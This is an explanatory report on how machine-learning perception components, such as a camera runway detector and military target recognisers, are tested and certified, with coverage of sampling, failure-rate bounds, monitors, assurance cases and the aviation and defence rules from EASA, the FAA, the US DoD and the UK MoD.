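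$$\binom{10}{2}\times 5^2=1{,}125$$

Suppose a test varies ten operating conditions, each with five levels. Each test case contains 45 pairs of levels, and 50 well-chosen cases are enough to include every possible pair. These few tests can find faults that depend on only one or two conditions, such as a detector that always fails when the sun is low and the runway is wet. They are much less thorough for faults that depend on three conditions, because 50 cases can include at most 6,000 of the 15,000 combinations of three levels.

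Pairwise coverage also can't measure a failure rate, because one image is enough to cover a pair. If the detector fails on a tenth of the images with low sun and a wet runway, a test with only one such image will probably miss the problem. The airline could use a pairwise set in simulation to look for faults and the random sample of real approaches to measure how often they occur.

Coverage may also be high only because the list of conditions is too short. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a network that marks railway track in photographs. The test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7 percent. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with no label for fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the images, the network's score for overlap with the true track fell from 57.7 to 43.9 percent.

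A serious objection to the whole procedure is that engineers choose ODD parameters that make sense to people, while a network may depend on something else. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. It did well on new X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources, although all five used the same approach positions. A pilot would not list the software used to generate the images as a landing condition. EASA's study identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and none of the tools tested could isolate even some of them. According to the study, measuring completeness objectively would require knowing everything that can occur and how often.

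Random selection from real flights partly answers this objection, because it includes conditions that nobody listed. If insects on the lens affect 1 approach in 100, about 78 of the 7,800 approaches in each condition will have them, and any failures they cause will count. A hazard that affects 1 approach in 10,000 may not appear within a condition, but even if it always caused a failure, it would account for only a tenth of the detector's maximum allowed failure rate. The test therefore puts an upper bound on the combined effect of the unlisted hazards that were present at the sampled airports during the recording period.

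### Collecting and sealing the test data

The airline should have someone other than the detector's developers collect the recordings. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes verification data as produced independently of the training data, and these data may include cases chosen to check a particular danger. The airline should report those chosen cases separately, since adding them to the random sample would distort the failure rate.

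Brown and colleagues describe two ways to keep test labels from developers. The developers can hand over the finished model to the evaluator, or they can receive the test images without labels and return the model's outputs. Handing over the model is safer, because developers who have the images could label and train on them. The evaluator can also record a digital fingerprint of every test file before testing starts, to detect any later change.

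The number of images can make a test seem larger than it is. The first version of LARD has 2,221 synthetic test images of only 79 runways, and 103 real photographs of 38 runways. Even if the 38 were a random sample of runways, a detector that found the runway in every photograph could still fail on up to 7.6 percent of runways. Ducoffe and colleagues limited the training set to a few hundred images per runway because thousands would have been too similar.

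Before they see the results, evaluators also need rules for which images to discard. The plan for LARD 2.0 implied nearly 150,000 images, but quality control removed about a quarter of them. Some virtual cameras had ended up inside hills, and some satellite pictures lacked runway markings. Those images were faulty, but the airline should keep blurred photographs from real approaches and include them in the test results.

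Evaluators then run controls. They search for flights or near-identical images that appear in both the training and test data. They also hide the runway, as researchers hid the vehicles in radar images, and check whether the detector still reports one. They should fill the space with surrounding ground, because a black rectangle in the shape of a runway might itself look like a runway. As another control, Brown and colleagues suggest that developers predict their test score in advance. A large gap between the prediction and the result can indicate overfitting.

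Passing these controls rules out only the shortcuts they were designed to find. The National Academies list finding practical ways to prevent or at least detect shortcuts as an open research problem, and describe the existing explanation tools as labour-intensive.

### Reading the results by condition

Suppose the detector produces these results on the sealed test:

| Condition | Approaches with a sustained wrong position, out of 7,800 | Upper bound per 1,000 approaches | Result |
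|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, sun high or behind | 0 | 0.38 | Pass |
| Clear day, low sun ahead | 5 | 1.35 | Fail |
| Clear night | 1 | 0.61 | Pass |
| Rain or haze | 2 | 0.81 | Pass |

Weighted by how common each condition is, the failure rate is about 1 in 11,600, less than a tenth of the limit of 1 in 1,000. A report that gave only this average would make the detector look very safe. The measured rate in low sun, 0.64 per 1,000, is also below the limit, but with only five failures, the test can't rule out a true rate above it.

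The airline shouldn't keep recording low-sun approaches until the bound happens to fall below the limit, because each new check gives a bad detector another chance to pass. It can ask the developers to improve the detector and then test the new version on new recordings, but collecting them would take most of another year at 24 low-sun landings a day. Or it can remove low sun from the ODD and give up camera guidance on 8 percent of landings.

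The airline can legitimately exclude the whole low-sun condition because the other three conditions passed separately. If it instead excluded only sun angles within 4 degrees of the runway after noticing that all five failures happened there, that boundary would come from the test results. The remaining low-sun approaches would then need a new test.

The four bounds need no correction for multiple tests as long as the detector must pass in every condition. If its true failure rate is above the limit in any one condition, it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing there, and so at most a 5 percent chance of passing overall.

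### At the edges and beyond

An aircraft can drift out of the ODD, and the airline needs to know what the detector does when that happens. LARD 2.0 labels a margin around its ODD, in which at least one parameter is outside its normal range but within twice the limit. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector to find only runways for which the aircraft was inside the ODD, and a second to also find runways for which it was in the margin. The table gives average precision out of 100. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

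| Trained to find runways | Score when only runways inside the ODD count | Score when margin runways also count | Extended score | Margin runways found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | 96.7 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 57% |
| Inside the ODD and in the margin | 87.0 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 95% |

Each detector outscores the other under the rule that matches its training. When only runways inside the ODD count, the second detector loses points for correctly detecting runways outside it. The right rule for the airline depends on the system. Detecting a runway from slightly outside the approach path could help a pilot return to the path, but at an airport with parallel runways it could also guide the aircraft towards the wrong runway. The requirement has to specify the rule before anyone compares scores.

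The extended score was designed to make comparisons less sensitive to the margin. For each detector, it counts whichever set of margin runways gives the highest score. It is useful for comparing performance inside the ODD but is a poor acceptance test. The two detectors score almost the same, even though one missed 43 percent of the margin runways and the other missed 5 percent.

Brown and colleagues recommend plotting performance against the size of a disturbance, such as blur, noise or a change of sensor. They ask for both random disturbances and the worst ones an algorithm can find. The airline could plot the failure rate as the aircraft moves 3, 4, 5 and 6 degrees off the centreline. If failures rise sharply just beyond 3 degrees, a half-degree error in the navigation system could endanger an aircraft that still appears to be inside the ODD. The airline should then tighten the limit by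 at least half a degree.

Mathematical proofs can supplement these tests. Formal methods can sometimes prove that no small change to a given image will alter the network's answer. In its study, EASA found these methods useful but noted that most results hold only close to a particular input. EASA also tried formulas that bound the gap between a network's performance on training data and on new data. These formulas gave precise answers for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. The National Academies say that real changes such as weather often can't be described as simple changes to pixels, so a proof about pixels may not cover rain.

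### Monitoring the inputs in service

After the test, the airline's detector may provide guidance only within the approach limits and never with low sun ahead. A runtime monitor enforces these rules in flight. It can calculate the sun's position from the time and the aircraft's heading, and it can get the aircraft's position from satellite navigation. Neither check uses the camera image, so image problems that cause detector errors won't affect them.

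A dirty lens can be detected only from the image. For such cases engineers use an out-of-distribution detector, which compares new images, or the network's internal response to them, with the training data. Sahu and Carlan tried one with a network that recognises stop signs. The network missed 3.3 percent of the signs in the original images and 32.6 percent after they added artificial snow. When the detector removed images that produced unfamiliar internal patterns, the network missed 7.9 percent of the signs in the remaining images. That is still more than twice the original rate, and they don't report how many images the detector removed.

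Goldman and Tsotsos object that developers also test such monitors on selected data, and they are largely right. The airline can properly measure the false alarm rate on its 31,200 random approaches, but the detection rate only for the kinds of unfamiliar image that someone has collected. According to the National Academies, a network can detect novelty only if it has learned features that distinguish new objects from known ones. The airline can still use the monitor as extra protection, but it shouldn't assume in its risk calculation that the monitor will catch kinds of problems nobody has tested it on.

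A monitor can also raise false alarms, and one that wrongly switches off guidance on 1 approach in 100 would use up the entire allowance for lost guidance. One engineer told Heyn and colleagues that passing a model's output through a second check lowered the rate of correct detections. Another objected to projects that rely on the monitor for all of the safety and don't examine the model. But having no monitor is worse, because a failure rate measured inside the ODD doesn't show how often the model will fail outside it.

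### Releasing in stages

The airline could begin with a silent test on every landing. It could then show pilots the system's estimate of the runway position while they fly as usual, and later let the system guide the aircraft on clear days with a pilot ready to take over. Guided landings at night and in rain would follow. Each stage needs its own exit criterion. Once pilots can see the estimates, the airline should also measure how often they notice a wrong one, because the original calculation assumed that they miss only 1 in 10.

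After release, the airline can compare each reported runway position with the aircraft's recorded track and count the errors. It also needs a fixed trigger for stopping and retesting. With about 9,000 landings a month, a detector with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will produce 0.9 failures a month on average. If the trigger is four failures in a month, chance alone will set it off about once every six years. If the failure rate rises to the limit of 1 in 1,000, the trigger has a 98 percent chance of going off within a month. A trigger of one failure would stop the system in most months even when the failure rate was well within the limit.

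Changes such as a new model version, a different lens, new image-processing software or a new group of airports should lead to a retest, even if no failures have occurred. The National Academies warn that small changes can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. EASA's study recommends repeating the earlier checks whenever system requirements change. Old recordings can test a new version of the model if its developers have never had access to them, but they can't test a new camera because they were made with the old one.

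### Assurance cases and their critics

An assurance case brings this evidence together in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. The best-known method for machine learning is AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the component's safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with an argument template and a list of the evidence needed.

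The airline's main claim might be that the detector gives a sustained wrong position on at most 1 approach in 1,000 in each of the three permitted conditions. That claim depends on others, including that the recordings are a fair sample of the airline's landings and that the monitor switches off guidance in low sun. Writing these claims down makes gaps easier to find. For example, a reviewer might notice that all the recordings came from 520 days when none of the airports had snow.

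Critics object that people can write an assurance case merely to justify a decision they have already made, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the Nimrod had a recently completed safety case. An official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

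A template can't prevent this, and a neural network makes it easier to fill pages with scores that have little to do with the hazard. The airline can reduce the risk by appointing a reviewer to look for evidence against the claims and by stating in advance what would disprove each one. If flight records show that the detector gave guidance in low sun, the claim about the monitor is false, and the airline has to withdraw the system until engineers find out why.

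## What aviation and defence authorities ask for

The airline in the runway example set its own limits and chose its own test flights. A real airline would also have to convince an aviation authority, and an air force would have to convince its defence ministry. Aviation authorities have approved flight software for decades, but they rarely ask for a measured failure rate, because nobody can run the billions of hours of tests needed to measure one.

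### How authorities approve ordinary flight software

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The amount of evidence required depends on how much harm a fault could do. Software that could cause a catastrophic accident is Level A and has to meet 71 objectives, while Level D software has to meet 26. The objectives cover how engineers write requirements, turn them into code and check the result. Meeting the objectives does not assign the software a failure rate.

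Suppose the software is required to sound a warning when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. A programmer writes a line of code for this requirement, and a reviewer can trace the line back to it. Testers then try the software with the gear up at 400 feet, the gear down at 400 feet and the gear up at 600 feet. These tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which must be shown for every decision in Level A code. If a reviewer finds code that doesn't trace to any requirement, engineers must remove or justify it.

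Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this documentation and verification as the foundation of software certification in aviation. The approach works when programmers write the software's behaviour into the code. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training, so a network that finds runways can use exactly the same code as one that finds cats.

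That code mostly multiplies and adds. Its few decisions, such as replacing a negative number with zero, occur millions of times for each image, so processing one photograph can run nearly every line and produce most outcomes of each decision. Engineers could reach almost complete code coverage without learning whether the detector works.

Searching for unwanted code doesn't help either. A radar model that relies on the grass has a function nobody requested, but that function is spread across many of the model's parameters, so a reviewer can't remove it by deleting a line of code. DO-178C still suits the ordinary software around the model, including the code that runs it, but the parameters and training data need another kind of evidence.

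### Learning assurance

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned steps by which a developer shows that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the model performs well enough on new inputs and under disturbance. The fullest published description is EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose second issue came out in March 2024. EASA has based its draft rules on that paper.

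A developer starts with the ODD and writes requirements for both the data and the model. The data requirements cover where each item came from, how annotators labelled it, how accurate it is, and how the developer protects it from corruption. They also specify how independent the training, validation and test sets must be from one another. For the runway detector, engineers would state here whether separate images, separate flights or separate airports are enough.

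EASA treats completeness and representativeness as separate properties. Data are complete if they cover the whole ODD, and representative if conditions occur in them about as often as in service. A dataset with one image of each permitted condition could be complete but very unrepresentative. A random sample of 1,000 approaches would be representative, but if a permitted kind of storm affects one approach in 10,000, the sample has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. The airline therefore needs deliberately chosen cases as well as its random sample.

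After training, the developer tests the model on the test set and examines how it behaves under disturbance. More testing follows when engineers install the model on the aircraft's computer, where they often store its numbers less precisely to save memory. This can change the model's answers, so a score from a laboratory computer may not apply to the installed version.

In a September 2026 paper for the heads of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarises the aim as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It suggests questions that authorities could ask applicants, such as how they selected and labelled the data, whether the tests cover abnormal as well as normal conditions, and how the evidence relates to the safety assessment. An applicant cannot answer any of these questions by citing 99 percent accuracy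 on a benchmark.

EASA also addresses AI tools that organisations use in their work. A tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, if people rely on that output, the tool needs approval in proportion to the risk. By that logic, software that labels runway images would need little scrutiny if people checked every label, but much more if they checked only a few and used the rest to support a safety claim.

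### AI levels and the draft European rules

EASA sorts applications into levels according to how the AI and the human user share the work.

| Level | What the AI does | A runway camera at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Counts runway types in old recordings |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information or decide | Shows the pilot where the runway is |
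| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Guides the aircraft while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands an aircraft with nobody supervising |

The level does not measure how dangerous a system is. A Level 1 display could contribute to a fatal accident if it showed the runway in the wrong place and the pilot believed it. EASA cautions that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person can realistically perform the expected role when something goes wrong.

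On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data. It contains draft specifications for AI trustworthiness, with guidance and ways to comply. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but EASA's consultation list gives a closing date of 10 March 2026, four months after publication.

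The proposal is still a draft. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules the final decision for 2027. The specifications will be generic, and EASA still has to use a second proposal to connect them to the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. EASA planned to put that proposal out for consultation in the first quarter of 2026, but it was not among the latest entries in the consultation list in late July, and the September paper mentions only the first proposal. EASA planned a further consultation, on aerodromes and other remaining fields, for the end of 2026.

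A company that wants approval sooner has to negotiate its project's requirements with EASA. EASA can use the concept paper in these negotiations, although the paper states that it is not definitive guidance. EASA has tried parts of the paper on a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing.

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The comment period ended on 12 August. The draft guidance therefore covers autonomous aircraft with no human supervisor, but the first set of proposed rules does not.

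### Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act

EASA wrote its proposal in response to the EU AI Act, the general European law on AI. Two of the Act's articles deal directly with test data.

Article 10 requires the training, validation and test sets for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. Developers must look for gaps in the data and for biases "likely to affect the health and safety of persons", a phrase EASA quotes in its slides on the proposal. This covers data that lacks night landings as well as data that leaves out groups of people.

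Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Developers must state the accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum level and lets developers choose the metric. A developer could declare 99 percent accuracy for the rare-crack detector described earlier, and the buyer would still need the base rate to work out that most of its alarms are false.

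These articles don't apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules, so the details depend on EASA. The Act excludes systems used only for military or defence purposes.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to postpone and simplify the duties and to amend the EU's basic aviation law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the adopted version took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

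### The FAA and the missing standard

The FAA has published less detailed expectations. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, is a plan for developing approval methods and doesn't bind applicants. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and apply what it learns to more critical ones, working within the existing aviation approval system where possible. It also wants engineers to avoid describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and operate it.

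The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. If engineers freeze a runway detector before testing, its test score describes the version that will fly. A detector that learns from each landing may differ from the tested version within a week, so the score may no longer apply. The FAA expects such systems to need different methods of assurance.

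Both authorities rely on industry to supply the detailed engineering standard. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US engineering association, has worked on it since 2019. The committee includes companies, authorities and universities (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE will publish the document as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. It would serve roughly the same purpose for the development of machine-learning components as DO-178C does for code.

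The committee has repeatedly needed more time to finish ED-324. EUROCAE's working-group page gave a target of 31 December 2025. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, the committee told an FAA meeting that it was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, lists ED-324 among the standards still under development.

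Until it appears, applicants have no engineering method that both authorities recognise, though there are signs of a common approach. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA sat on the group that helped develop EASA's proposal, alongside Amazon, Thales, CAE and Boeing. The companies know what engineers can demonstrate, but they also have an interest in rules that their own products can meet.

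### Before a US weapon enters service

Civil authorities don't approve weapons. In the United States, the Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War) sets its own policy and runs its own tests. Its main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify the hardware and software, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions. If its behaviour changes, for instance because it has learned from new data, it must be tested again.

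Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator are exempt. A program that only suggests targets, as the one in the Air Force's 2021 test appears to have done, would probably be exempt too, though it would still need testing. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

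Under US law, a major weapons programme also can't normally move to full production until it has completed an operational test, in which ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic combat conditions. Simulation alone doesn't count, and the law largely bars the contractor's employees from helping to run the test. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to Congress and to the head of the department on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

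In December 2024 the director's office issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Five months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He described some of its work as redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

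The cut kept the legal duty to test but halved the number of people who check whether the tests are good enough. These checks are especially laborious for a learned model because a count of hits and misses doesn't show where the training images came from, whether any resemble the test images, or which conditions are missing. A reviewer has to find these things out separately.

### The British approach

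The UK Ministry of Defence published *JSP 936*, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons, and covers a system's whole life. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess ethical risks, and projects with more serious risks need approval from more senior people, up to ministers.

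JSP 936 builds on five principles that Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022, including reliability and the reduction of bias and harm. The older safety rules still apply, and JSP 936 doesn't set a minimum score for a model. A project that puts a runway detector in a military aircraft would need a safety case for the aircraft and its intended use. The Military Aviation Authority regulates that process.

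This gives a project more freedom than a fixed accuracy threshold would, because the team can derive its own limit from the hazards, as the airline did. The reviewer then has to judge both the limit and the evidence that the system meets it. A British project could satisfy every procedural requirement and still have a biased test set if nobody with the right knowledge examined how the team chose the data.

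### Who holds the test data

In civil aviation the applicant normally collects the data, runs most of the tests and shows the authority the results. Independence in DO-178C means that someone other than the author checks the work, but that person can belong to the same company. Such a check can catch a programming mistake, but it is less likely to catch a company-wide habit of testing at convenient airports, because the checker may share that habit.

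EASA asks authorities to consider what documents, test evidence and audit access they need, and which parts need independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe one answer for every application. An authority could ask the applicant for a frozen detector, then test it on recordings the applicant has never seen, but somebody would have to pay for the recordings and keep them current.

Defence ministries are well placed to keep a sealed set of test images and run each contractor's model on it, because they own test ranges and captured equipment and employ the people who will use the weapon. But if the contractor owns the training data, government testers can't search it for copies of the test images. The contract therefore has to secure access to both the training data and the test images before the company delivers anything.

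Classified test images are unlikely to turn up on the web and in the training data of a commercial language model, but secrecy also means that few people can look for mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan found the leakage in the civil-war studies because they had the data and code, which a researcher without security clearance can't get for a missile. Outsiders know about the Air Force's failed targeting test only because a general talked about it.

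A ministry could partly make up for this by clearing a second team with no stake in the programme to repeat the analysis, and by allowing that team to publish at least its conclusions. Sharing the analysis more widely would be risky, because a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails is also useful to the enemy.

### When an opponent chooses the conditions

Engineers testing a runway detector can sample last year's landing approaches and expect next year's weather and traffic to be fairly similar. An army can't assume that enemy vehicles will look like those in its earlier images, because the enemy will hide them in whatever way works best.

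A hypothetical recogniser identifies 95 percent of vehicles in the open and 60 percent of those under camouflage nets. If nets cover a tenth of the vehicles in the test, it scores 91.5 percent. If the enemy then covers nine tenths of its vehicles, accuracy falls to 63.5 percent, although the model hasn't changed. When the enemy can choose the conditions, the useful figure is the lowest accuracy in any of them, not the average. A pass mark for each condition therefore protects a defence ministry against a change in the mix, just as it protects the airline. It doesn't protect against untested conditions, which an enemy has a reason to create.

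Decoys can make a recogniser's alarms less reliable even if they don't hide any real launchers. Suppose the recogniser detects 90 percent of real launchers and mistakes 30 percent of inflatable ones for real. With 100 of each, 75 percent of its alarms are correct. If the enemy sets out 1,000 decoys instead, only 23 percent are correct, and a commander who acts on the alarms would fire most of the missiles at decoys. The detection rate and the false alarm rate are the same in both cases.

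This is why the directive's demand for adaptive opponents is important. Testers can assign a separate team to defeat the model, with time to learn its weaknesses and freedom to change paint, nets and decoys. The result still isn't an estimate of accuracy in a future war, because the enemy may find the same simple tricks as the team or, with more time or better ideas, find tricks the team missed.

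### When there are few tests

Military testers also have far fewer trials. An airline with 300 landings a day can record thousands of approaches, but a live missile shot may cost millions of dollars and destroy the missile. If 20 independent shots all succeed, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is still 13.9 percent, and if two of them fail, it is 28 percent.

Engineers supplement live shots with simulation and use the live shots to check the simulator, but 20 shots provide only a weak check. If a simulator predicts that 2 percent of shots will fail, 20 successes in a row are consistent with that prediction, but they would also occur 12 percent of the time if the true failure rate were 10 percent. Testers can learn more from each shot if they compare the whole flight with the simulated one, including what the sensor recorded and when the software recognised the target, than if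 they record only a hit or a miss.

Civil aviation gets around the same difficulty by relying on the quality of the development process, analysis of the whole system and backup equipment. Defence programmes use these too, but they can also accept risks that no airline could. For example, an unreliable drone may be worth using if the alternative is to send a pilot. Under the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, an official of suitable rank must formally accept each remaining risk.

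That reasoning holds only if the official knows how large the risk is. It is also stronger for risks to the weapon's users than for risks to nearby civilians, who gain nothing from the weapon and have no say in the decision.

### Too vague to check

Werner and colleagues, who tried to apply EASA's framework, offer the most specific technical criticism of it. They argue that it sets high-level objectives but gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the learned component. For the runway detector, this means turning "lands at regional airports" into a list of image properties, with ranges and frequencies, that somebody can compare with a dataset. They also want a traceable link between the assumptions and the evidence, which is what made DO-178C checkable.

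The AI Act's wording has a similar weakness. Two companies could test similar detectors, one on 300 approaches and the other on 30,000, and both could call their data "sufficiently representative". An assessor could not reject the smaller set without first deciding how large an error is acceptable. EASA's MLEAP research found no tool that could measure representativeness in general, so more precise wording alone would not fix this.

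General wording is defensible because EASA wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system, and no single sample size would suit both a maintenance aid and an automatic landing system. The rules could still require every applicant to state a limit, a sampling plan and a confidence level before testing. An assessor could then check each project against its own numbers.

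In *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch objects to the American directive's waiver and to its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It prefers a requirement for meaningful human control. A tester can measure how long an operator has to stop an attack and how often operators notice a wrong target, but the directive doesn't specify what result would count as appropriate.

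### Too slow to be useful

Hegseth, the best-placed critic of slow approval, treats slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfect systems in his January 2026 AI strategy for the department. He wants new commercial models available to the department within 30 days of their public release, and he includes testing and certification among the processes where officials should remove obstacles. The strategy also provides for a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

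He has a reasonable case for some uses. If staff use a language model to summarise documents and can check the summaries, a year of approval work could leave them with an obsolete model and little gain in safety. An opponent who adopts useful software sooner may also put soldiers at risk. Old approvals can also be a hazard if a rule delays fixing a known fault.

Thirty days is very little time to show that a system has a low failure rate. In the runway example, the airline would make 9,000 landings in that time, about 450 of them in rain or haze. Even if the detector made no errors on those 450, the upper bound on its failure rate in such weather would be 0.67 percent, nearly seven times the airline's limit. More staff could shorten the paperwork, but the airline would still have to wait for enough landings in rain or haze.

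The deadline applies to general commercial models, and the department does not have to apply it to weapons. However, Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, which the department can rewrite or waive. The law requires operational testing for major programmes, so only Congress can remove that requirement. Many AI tools reach the armed forces outside those programmes, as software updates or small purchases, and for these departmental policy provides most of the protection.

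Civil aviation is moving slowly. The committee behind ED-324 is in its eighth year, and EASA expects to finish its first specifications in 2027, four years after the roadmap that called for them. Military & Aerospace Electronics expects manufacturers to begin with narrow uses that engineers can verify thoroughly and to expand from there. Companies could avoid part of the delay by recording operational data now, with the model switched off or silent. Collecting the recordings takes months regardless of what the final rules require, and the recordings don't depend on which model the company eventually submits.
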